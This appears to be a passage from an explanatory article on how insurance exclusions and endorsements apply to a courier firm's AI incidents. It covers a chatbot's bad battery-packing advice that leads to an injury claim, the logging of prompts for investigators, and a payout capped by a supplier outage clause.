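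In the third scenario, the AI exclusion could leave Halden with no liability cover for a claim. A shopkeeper follows bad advice from Halden's chatbot on packing a loose battery, and the parcel catches fire in the shop before Halden collects it. A shop assistant is burned and sues for $800,000. If an employee had given the same advice by telephone, the general liability policy would probably have paid. Under the exclusion, CG 40 47, Halden has to argue that the battery was faulty and would have caught fire however it was packed. Beazley's regulatory cover doesn't help with a private lawsuit. Its shutdown cover might pay for lost bookings if Halden switched off the chatbot after the fire.

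Hinton reports a warning from Joani Green of S-RM that traditional logs may not be enough to reconstruct an AI incident. S-RM and AXA XL add in a joint report that investigators can be less sure of what happened when a company keeps no record of prompts and responses. Such a record could support Halden's claim on Beazley, but it would also help the liability insurer prove that the injury arose out of generative AI.

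Halden could ask its liability insurer to use CG 40 48 instead, which would restore cover for the burned assistant, or look for a specialist policy that includes bodily injury. Fenwick also suggests filling gaps between policies with a captive, an insurer that a business owns to cover its own risks. That may suit a large group, but a courier company with one serious claim would mostly be paying it with its own money.

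In the last scenario, the provider of Halden's booking AI has an accidental four-day outage, which costs Halden $120,000 a day. The supplier clause pays $455,000 after the retention. A ten-day outage would cost Halden $1.2 million, but the clause would pay no more than $500,000. The shutdown endorsement wouldn't add anything, because Halden didn't suspend the AI.

Halden might receive nothing if it rents its booking software from a company that uses another company's model. The policy covers only suppliers that have a written contract with Halden, and excludes interruptions to computers that such a supplier doesn't operate. If the model goes down while the software company's own computers keep running, Beazley could argue that the outage wasn't at a covered supplier. Halden may not have known about the model's provider before the outage.
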